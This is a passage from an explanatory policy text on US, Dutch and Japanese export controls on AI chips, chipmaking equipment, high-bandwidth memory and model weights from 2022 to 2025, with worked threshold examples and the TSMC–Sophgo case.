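In 2022, BIS restricted American chipmaking machines and American staff but did not write an FDPR for chipmaking equipment. A Dutch or Japanese company could generally still sell a machine to an advanced Chinese factory if the machine's controlled US content was 25% or less and no US person took part. American toolmakers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Lam Research alone expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. The controls would also achieve little if Chinese factories could replace American machines with Japanese ones.

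The Biden administration therefore asked the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar restrictions. Since 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government had already not let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. These are the only machines that can print the finest features of the most advanced chips in a single exposure. The administration now also wanted limits on the best machines of the previous generation. These use immersion lithography, in which deep ultraviolet light passes through a film of water between the lens and the silicon.

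Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures exactly and would make its own assessment. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, thought the company had sacrificed enough. He pointed out that China accounted for about 15% of ASML's sales but 25% or more of sales at some American equipment companies.

The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but did not publish it. In March, Schreinemacher told parliament in a letter that the Netherlands would introduce national controls. The letter did not mention China or ASML. It gave three aims: to keep Dutch technology out of unwanted uses such as advanced weapons, to avoid strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

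Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister, said that Japan was meeting its responsibility as a technological nation to contribute to international peace, and that it had no particular country in mind. The rules nevertheless made it harder to export to China than to 42 friendly destinations.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
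| Equipment | EUV lithography and its protective mask films; the more precise immersion machines; some deposition tools | 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection |
| Licence needed for | Exports outside the European Union | All destinations, with simpler procedures for 42 |
| Companies most affected | ASML, ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Screen and others |

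Both governments presented the controls as sovereign decisions on national security, and legally they were, since Dutch and Japanese officials would decide on each licence under their own legislation. But it seems very unlikely that either country would have acted when it did without American pressure. Both must also have known that BIS could write an FDPR for their machines if talks failed, since it had already written one for chips. China, which had brought a World Trade Organization complaint against the US controls in December 2022, accused Washington of coercing its allies.

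The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. They applied to listed machines, whereas BIS restricted even ordinary parts bound for an advanced Chinese factory. A Japanese company could still sell an unlisted tool to a plant that no American company could supply without a licence. This difference remained a source of dispute and led to the equipment FDPR of December 2024.

### New chip thresholds in October 2023

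Within weeks, Nvidia had found a way round the 2022 controls, which covered only chips that met thresholds for both computing power and link speed. It made a version of the A100 with the same computing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It sold this chip, the A800, in China without a licence and later did the same with the H800, a modified H100. Slower links made large training runs less efficient, but BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

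On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold. It kept the measure of computing power, now called TPP and with a clearer formula, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only area made with non-planar transistors counts. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones with the same combined computing power.

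For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds were as follows:

| Class | TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

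A chip that meets the tests for both classes belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter class. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls in 3A090.a. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and falls in neither class. A Chinese buyer can use many such low-density chips but has to pay for much more silicon to get the same amount of computing.

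Sellers of chips in the weaker class could use a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. They had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether they could use the exception. The exception also covered gaming and other non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Non-data-centre chips below 4,800 were outside 3A090. BIS wanted to monitor sales of chips that a well-funded developer could combine to train a large model, without restricting ordinary consumer products.

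The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits. Any fixed threshold encourages companies to design chips just below it, but the new thresholds allowed much less computing power than the old ones. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

BIS also put Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI chips, on the Entity List. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that the listing included several of their subsidiaries. Because their entries carried footnote 4, foreign foundries needed a licence to make even their less powerful chips.

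### More countries and the headquarters test

The 2022 chip controls depended on where the goods were going, so a Chinese company could buy through another country. BIS extended the licence requirement to Macau in January 2023 and to more than 40 other countries that October, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The October expansion covered countries that BIS had listed over concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, except those also in its groups of close partners, such as Israel, which was on the missile technology list.

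BIS said it wanted to block diversion through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. Most of these countries were not suspected as final users themselves, so licence applications for them generally had a presumption of approval. The licence requirement still gave Washington a say over data centres in the Gulf, because an Emirati company that wanted Nvidia's best chips now depended on an American licence, even if it had no Chinese partner.

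Controls based on a list of destination countries could not stop a Chinese company from buying chips for its office or data centre in Germany. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were operating data centres outside China. It therefore required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to any company that was headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, and it reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

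In 2022 BIS mostly used the location of a company's headquarters to relax the rules, treating a Korean-owned factory in China more leniently than a Chinese-owned one. In 2023 it used the same test to extend the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The test is easy to justify as a way to stop evasion, since a parent can usually direct how its subsidiary uses a chip. But it also means that the United States treats companies registered under a host country's laws differently depending on who owns them.

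The headquarters test did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in someone else's data centre. A commenter had warned that cloud services could make the chip controls ineffective. BIS shared the concern but only asked for advice on how to regulate such services.

Foreign manufacturers also complained that they had to trace technology, customers and final uses through long supply chains. Some warned that if the FDPR covered even low-level goods, foreign companies would remove American technology from their products. One commenter proposed limiting the China rules to products that already needed a licence for China. BIS refused to narrow the rules but said it would watch for signs that companies were removing US content. It also required American exporters to put the classification of advanced chips and computers on their invoices, so that foreign buyers could see what they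 had received.

### The older ASML machines

The companion rule on equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to control. Both governments set their thresholds by overlay error, which is how far out of line a machine places one layer of a chip on the next. The Dutch government required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models. The American threshold was 2.40 nanometres, so it also covered the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

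BIS brought these machines within US jurisdiction through the de minimis rule. ASML builds them in the Netherlands, but they contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Their US content had been too low to meet the 25% threshold. Covington notes that the new rule lowered the threshold to zero for certain lithography equipment going to factories that made advanced chips. The change did not apply to machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

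US officials were concerned because a factory can make advanced chips on older immersion machines by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and wastes more chips than using EUV. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made this way by SMIC, China's largest foundry. The timing of the release strengthened the American case for tighter controls, although SMIC had bought its machines before the new restrictions.

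ASML said that the rule would affect only a limited number of Chinese factories. Wennink estimated that the new Dutch and American measures together could reduce ASML's sales of machines to China by 10% to 15%. Members of the Dutch parliament asked Schreinemacher why Washington could decide on exports of a Dutch machine that her own government had left uncontrolled. She said that the United States had assessed the risk differently, and she argued for a more unified European approach. The Netherlands did not order ASML to disregard the American rule, whereas France had given Dresser-France such an order in 1982.

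Shortly before the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for ASML to ship newer immersion machines to China, reportedly after an American request. In September 2024 it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own licensing requirements, a restriction it had declined to impose a year earlier. Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, cited growing security risks from advances in technology. Because of the exclusion in the American rule, this returned the licensing decision for these machines to the Dutch government, so ASML could apply there instead of to Washington.

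## Controls on foreign chipmaking tools, memory and foundries, December 2024 to January 2025

BIS's 2022 controls did not apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking machines, and Chinese factories kept buying machines built outside the United States. On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added two versions of the FDPR for such machines and a control on the memory that AI processors need. In January 2025, a second rule required foreign foundries to check who was really ordering their chips.

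### The equipment rule and footnote 5

The equipment FDPR covers machines that BIS regards as specific to advanced chips, including certain etching, deposition, cleaning and lithography tools. It applies whenever the seller knows the machine is going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, whoever the buyer is.

The footnote 5 FDPR covers a longer list of equipment but only certain buyers. Many of the additional machines, such as ASML's older immersion models, can help make advanced chips but also have ordinary uses, so BIS did not think they justified a licence requirement for all of China. A seller needs a licence only if a company marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List is a party to the deal, or if the item will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders.

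BIS added 140 names to the Entity List on the same day. Most were Chinese toolmakers, whose suppliers now needed licenses to sell them American parts. BIS applied footnote 5 to 16 companies, including SMIC and several chipmakers that worked with Huawei. It reviews license applications case by case when a machine outside the footnote 5 requirements does the same job, unless the company's entry says otherwise. A Taiwanese toolmaker could therefore argue that refusing it a license would only shift the sale to a Japanese competitor.

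CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, was not on the list. Six weeks later BIS extended the footnote 5 provisions to any factory of concern that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, listed or not. It also corrected its definition of advanced DRAM. In December it had taken the dimensions of an 18-nanometre chip from an industry roadmap, but these were for a theoretical chip smaller than those factories made. The January rule raised the threshold for memory cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, which brought more Chinese plants under control.

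### How one chip brings a machine under US law

Suppose a company in Singapore designs an etching machine without American software and builds it in a factory with no American equipment. Earlier versions of the FDPR would not have covered the machine. Under the December rule, it meets the input test if its control board contains a chip from a Taiwanese foundry that inspected the chip with an American tool, because the chip comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of listed US technology.

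BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making a chip. An American testing machine at the packaging plant would therefore be enough to meet the foreign direct product rule's condition on American equipment, even if the foundry had no American tools.

BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools, or foreign tools based on American technology, are so common in chip factories that it can presume any chip was made with them. It told sellers to treat even one chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. To resolve it, a seller would have to show that no such tool was used to make any chip in the machine, and very few could.

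BIS argued that the machines cannot work without chips and that factories could not have made those chips without US technology. It also pointed out that the same machines already needed a licence when exported from the United States to advanced Chinese factories. But the rule's wording is broader than BIS's argument, since the chip does not have to be important to the machine. The American connection is also more remote than in the case of Seagate, which used American-derived equipment in its own plants. Here, a supplier's supplier may have used such equipment to make a minor part.

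This part of the FDPR covers only chips made outside the United States, so a machine containing a US-origin chip could have fallen outside the controls. BIS covered such machines with the matching zero de minimis limit.

### The countries excused

The equipment FDPR does not require a US licence for machines shipped from 33 countries, unless the seller has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. They are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. The list therefore includes the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

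According to BIS, the exempt countries belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to restrict the equipment themselves. That does not fully explain the list, because South Korea belongs to the same regimes but is not on it. A country left off can still gain the exemption from the equipment rule by adopting equivalent controls. The Netherlands and Japan did not have to adopt equivalent controls, so their companies could keep selling machines that an American company could not. The pending MATCH Act would end this arrangement.

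The footnote 5 rule is more complicated because the licence requirement depends on both where the machine ships from and who owns the seller. It also depends heavily on whether the machine is classified under 3B993, which covers several kinds of machine with both advanced and ordinary uses.

| Seller and place of shipment | Machines that need a licence for a footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|
| Any company without a Chinese parent, from one of the 33 countries | None |
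| Any company without a Chinese parent, from South Korea | 3B993 machines, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| A local or American company, from Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel | The whole footnote 5 list |
| A company based in one of the 33 countries, from the same four places | 3B993 machines |
| A company with a Chinese parent, from anywhere abroad | 3B993 machines at first, the whole list from January 2025 |

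Under this wording, an American toolmaker's factory in Malaysia needs licences for more kinds of machine than a Japanese competitor's factory there. Lam Research and Applied Materials both have large plants in South-East Asia, so some of the most exposed companies in the countries left out were American.

That may be one reason none of the five governments protested as Europe did in 1982. South Korea's trade ministry said that the rule affected few Korean toolmakers and that it expected the impact to be small. China responded most strongly. On 3 December it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it threatened to hold companies in other countries liable if they passed Chinese supplies on to American buyers.

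### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the delay. It consists of DRAM chips that are stacked, connected vertically and placed beside the processor in the same package. At the end of 2024, only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made HBM in large volumes. Chinese designers of AI processors relied on imports.

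BIS defined the controlled product by its memory bandwidth density:

density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres.

The control covers any stack of high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation that Nvidia used in the H100, can deliver about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 7.4. BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It measured density instead of total speed so that buyers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

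HBM now came under the advanced computing FDPR, so SK Hynix and Samsung needed a US licence to send it from Korea to China. The exemption for 33 countries covers only chipmaking equipment, so it would not have applied to HBM even if South Korea had been on the list. BIS set a presumption of denial for licences to supply buyers that were headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent, even if the buyers were located elsewhere, and a presumption of approval for other companies' operations in China.

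The control applies only to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the rules for the processor apply. Nvidia could therefore keep selling its H20, which contains HBM, in China for the time being, while Huawei could not buy the same memory for its own processors.

A licence exception lets American and allied suppliers send high-bandwidth memory stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, in effect the older ones, to packaging plants in China. The supplier must sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packager. If the packager is not American or allied, it must send the finished chips back, and the supplier must count the stacks inside them. If the numbers shipped and returned differ by more than 1%, the supplier must investigate before shipping more, and report to BIS within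 60 days if it cannot explain the difference.

Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia. Samsung had struggled to qualify its newest memory with Nvidia and was selling older stacks to Chinese customers, who bought heavily in 2024 because they expected a ban. In January 2025 Samsung told investors that the export controls would be one reason for lower HBM sales that quarter. The South Korean government acknowledged some effect on memory makers but thought they could limit it by switching to sales that the rule still allowed.

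The stockpiles softened the effect on Huawei. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyse them, found Samsung and SK Hynix components, including an older generation of HBM, in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This does not show that either company broke the rules, since Huawei's suppliers could have bought the memory before the control began. Once the stockpiles run out, imported memory may be harder to replace than foreign processor manufacturing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that China's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, but described HBM as the bottleneck.

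### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI processor at the time, and found a die (the bare piece of silicon before packaging) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reported. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

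The US government did not accept the denial. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. The House Select Committee on China describes Sophgo as a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024 (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

In April 2025 Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported, citing two people familiar with the investigation, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The fine could be that large because the maximum depends on the value of the transactions. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, BIS would normally begin by sending the company a proposed charging letter and giving it 30 days to reply. As of early December 2026, neither the Commerce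 Department nor TSMC had announced a charge, a fine or a settlement.

BIS could bring a case under the Huawei rule, but it would have to show that TSMC knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that Huawei was behind the orders. The controls on advanced chips might be easier to apply, because a chip above the thresholds needed a licence for any buyer in China, including Sophgo. According to published figures, the 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 320 × 16 = 5,120, above the limit of 4,800. TSMC could reply that Sophgo had misdescribed the chip, but this would probably reduce a civil fine and not remove liability, since BIS can fine companies for unintentional violations.

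Other cases, such as Seagate's $300 million settlement, give only a rough idea of how much TSMC is likely to be fined. In June 2026 Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to pay $36 million over unlicensed sales of sensors and software to Huawei, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). A very large fine on TSMC would be awkward for Washington, which depends on the company for most of its advanced chips and wants it to build more factories in the United States.

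### The foundry due diligence rule

The Sophgo affair exposed a weakness in how foundries checked their orders. A customer could understate a chip's performance, and the foundry might have no reliable way to find out, because contracts could forbid it to examine the design files and the files are hard to interpret. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a die that appeared to have modest performance and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

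BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it issued on 16 January, reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager wants to ship a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre level or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre processor in 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class. That covers many phone, car and networking chips too. The presumption falls away in three situations:

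- **A trusted designer.** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company counts as "authorised".
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** A packager on BIS's list makes the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

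Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as

90 million × 300 = 27 billion,

which is below the limit. Two such dies in one package count as 54 billion, so the foundry cannot clear the product by looking at a single die. The test still leaves room for Chinese phone chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, which TSMC began making on a 3-nanometre process after the rule took effect, has 19 billion transistors.

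The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most were American, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, but the list also included MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan and Infineon from Germany. Authorised designers are companies that are based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer was to keep it only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days, but a BIS (2026) rule issued that month moved the deadline to 31 December. Companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or Country Group D:5 cannot be approved or authorised designers.

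Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. They give the designer's name and contact details, the product names and the quantities sold. They also submit a form recording their checks, such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

BIS chose to work through the foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many design them. TSMC and Samsung now screen customers on behalf of the US government. A Taiwanese foundry may have to tell Washington what a German designer is making and how much. BIS also decides which packagers' statements a foundry can accept, and its first list named only 24 companies, most of them in Asia. Within weeks, TSMC reportedly told Chinese customers that it would withhold chips at 16 nanometres and below unless an approved packager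 handled them. This moved business towards the listed companies, although no Asian government had chosen them.

A designer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates has fewer options than one in Taiwan. Until BIS approves the designer, the foundry must treat its chip as a controlled AI processor, even if the chip is meant for a network switch, unless it stays below the transistor limit.

The presumption determines only how to classify a chip, so a separate provision has to require the licence. One already existed for China, but for many other countries the requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the same week and stopped enforcing four months later. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the end of enforcement had reopened Huawei's route, since a foundry might again supply an unvetted front company in Singapore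 or Malaysia without a licence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in August 2026 to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He thought many companies were already behaving as though it did. In November BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption, and TSMC then paused some shipments to Chinese designers, according to Morales (2026).

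## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal, January to May 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended licensing requirements for AI chip exports to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. BIS released the rule on 13 January, formally published it on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule, so most of the new requirements never applied in practice.

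BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to China and more than 40 other countries. But a company in Poland, India or Malaysia could buy unlimited numbers without a licence, unless it had a Chinese parent. BIS now wanted to regulate those sales too, because Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without a licence requirement. It also wanted to influence where anyone, friendly or not, could assemble enough chips to train the most capable AI models.

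### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send a data-centre chip in class 3A090.a, or a computer containing one, to any country. BIS changed the advanced computing FDPR to match by replacing its list of destinations with the word "worldwide". Whether the seller needed an individual licence depended on the country group:

| Group | Members | Treatment of data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
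| Partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No individual licence for companies that were both located and headquartered in the group or the United States |
| Middle group | Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Licence, with a limit for each country; exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies |
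| Embargoed | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China and Russia | Licence, presumption of denial, as before |

Officials and journalists soon called the groups tiers, with the partners in tier one and the middle group in tier two.

BIS said that the partners' governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and that companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain how it had judged any particular country. Six weeks earlier, in December, it had trusted Poland, Switzerland and most other European countries to control exports of chipmaking machines themselves, but the January rule did not make Poland or Switzerland partners. Taiwan and South Korea became partners even though they were not on the December list. BIS did not explain these differences, though it may have had good reasons for them, since licensing a few toolmakers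 is a different task from guarding a large data centre.

Before using the exception, a partner company buying chips had to sign a certificate promising that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to a company based outside the partner group or rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate once the buyer's purchases reached 253 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

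Two other exceptions exempted most ordinary trade from the rule. Gaming chips and others not meant for data centres could go anywhere outside the embargoed countries without an individual licence. Private manufacturers could also import chips to build into products for customers outside those countries. If a company assembled servers in Malaysia for such customers, for example, the chips it imported for them did not count towards Malaysia's limit.

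### What a middle-group country could buy

BIS gave each middle-group country the same allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, that comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval up to that total and refuse them afterwards. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the allocation, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting.

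BIS set the limit in computing power, so the same allocation would cover fewer chips as chips became faster. Nvidia's B200, which was just entering the market, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the allocation would have covered about 22,000 B200s.

Under an exemption for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence and without using up the national allocation. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its orders through subsidiaries. The chips also had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, questioned whether Washington could stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place small orders. Anthropic, the American AI developer,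 supported the rule but wanted BIS to lower the limit for a similar reason.

BIS said the country allocation would let companies develop any model short of the most advanced, which it defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The allocation may have been enough to train one of those too. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a country that put its whole allocation of 49,900 H100s into one cluster could have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. A buyer with 1,700 chips would have needed almost five years.

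### Approved data-centre companies

A company that wanted more chips could apply for validated end user (VEU) status. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024 and now split it in two.

National status let a company from anywhere outside the embargoed group build data centres in one country. Its limit rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | In H100s |
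|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| October to December 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These figures are totals of what the company had installed under the programme. They convert to such round numbers of H100s that BIS probably calculated them in that unit. BIS set them about a year behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models, and it expected that size to grow eightfold in two years.

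Several companies could hold national status in the same country, and their chips did not count towards the country's allocation. A country could therefore have far more than the 50,000 chips quoted in most press reports. If BIS approved three companies for national status in one country, that country could have had almost a million H100s by 2027.

Only companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could get universal status. One approval let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group, but BIS allowed them to put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

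Both kinds of status came with many security conditions. Data centres had to meet the standard that US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

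Some of the conditions had little to do with the data center itself. The company had to remove Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese network equipment from its supply chain, and follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were American. It also had to tell BIS about joint ventures with Chinese companies and most Chinese shareholdings. BIS had no direct power to regulate the investments of an Emirati or Brazilian company, but it could make following these restrictions a condition for receiving the chips.

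### Building a large data centre in Poland

Suppose that a Polish cloud company wanted to open a data centre near Warsaw in early 2026 with 100,000 H100s. It would need

100,000 × 15,832 = 1,583,200,000 TPP.

The small-order exemption would cover 1,700 chips a year, and Poland's allocation would cover about half the project. The Polish government could double the allocation by giving assurances, but the resulting 1.58 billion TPP would still be slightly less than the project needed, and no other Polish buyer could get a licence. The company would therefore need national status, which allowed 1.899 billion TPP at the start of 2026.

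An American cloud company with the same plan would apply for universal status. The two companies would face different conditions:

| | Polish company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval covers | Poland only | Every country outside the embargoed group |
| Decision | Review by several agencies, with no deadline | Within 30 days of a complete application, "as appropriate" |
| Conditions | Published guidelines, plus any that BIS added for Poland | Published guidelines only |
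| Customers | Names reported to BIS | No list required |
| Another country | A new application | 180 days' notice before the first shipment |
| Limit in early 2026 | 120,000 H100s | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power |

The Polish company would also have to explain how it could prove that its chips were still in Poland, for instance by timing signals between them and secure servers nearby. Its national status might also depend on the Polish government. One passage of the rule required an arrangement between Warsaw and Washington, but another said only that BIS might seek assurances before granting the status.

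The 7% limit could restrict how much the American company built in Poland. It would need about 1.43 million H100s worldwide to put 100,000 there, and only the largest cloud companies were anywhere near that total in early 2025. A company with 300,000 could put 21,000 in Poland. It would have to apply for an individual licence or national status to build a bigger site.

Neither company could train a model above the 10^26 threshold at the site without permission. But the American company could store such a model there and sell access to Polish customers, if it met the security conditions. The Polish company could not store one in a data centre it both owned and operated. In practice, Polish customers who wanted the most advanced closed models from a data centre in Poland would have had to buy from a company based in a partner country or the United States.

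### The control on model weights

Training an AI model adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can more easily remove its safeguards. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule's restrictions on weights as the first export controls of their kind.

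BIS created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending them to a company headquartered in a partner country needed no individual licence, provided the company stored them in a secure place outside the embargoed countries. Licence applications for companies headquartered elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. BIS argued that this was justified because someone who stole the weights once could keep and copy them indefinitely.

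A new version of the FDPR extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad. It treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product, and worked in two steps:

1. **The chip.** A Taiwanese foundry makes an AI processor with American tools. The advanced computing FDPR makes the processor subject to the EAR.
2. **The model.** A French company trains a model on a cluster of these processors in France. Since the processors are a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights, the weights are subject to the EAR too.

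The rule would apply even if the French company employed no Americans, used no American data and worked with no American cloud provider. If the company later adjusted the model on unrestricted hardware, the weights would still be subject to the EAR. It could share them with a German customer, or keep a copy in its own secure data centre in Poland, but it would need a US licence to give them to a Polish customer. The rule's wording might even cover a Chinese model trained on Huawei's processors, because those processors had probably been designed or made with American software or tools. BIS could not realistically have enforced the rule against such a model.

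BIS also told cloud companies in the United States that if they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, they should ask whether the customer planned to send the weights to India. The rule did not restrict access to a model over the internet, so an Indian company could still use the most capable American models without holding a copy.

BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights. It said that no such model was known to have taken 10^26 operations to train, and that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. This gave developers an odd incentive to publish, since the French company could avoid the licence requirement for its Polish customer by releasing the weights to everyone, including users in China. The threshold for closed models would also rise if someone published a model that took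 more than 10^26 operations to match, because BIS saw no point in restricting models weaker than those people could already download.

The number of training operations is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model a week after the rule came out. It had built R1 on a model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, some 3% of the rule's threshold, and R1 came close to the best American models on several reasoning tests. BIS had said it would consider better metrics if they became available.

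### Objections in Europe

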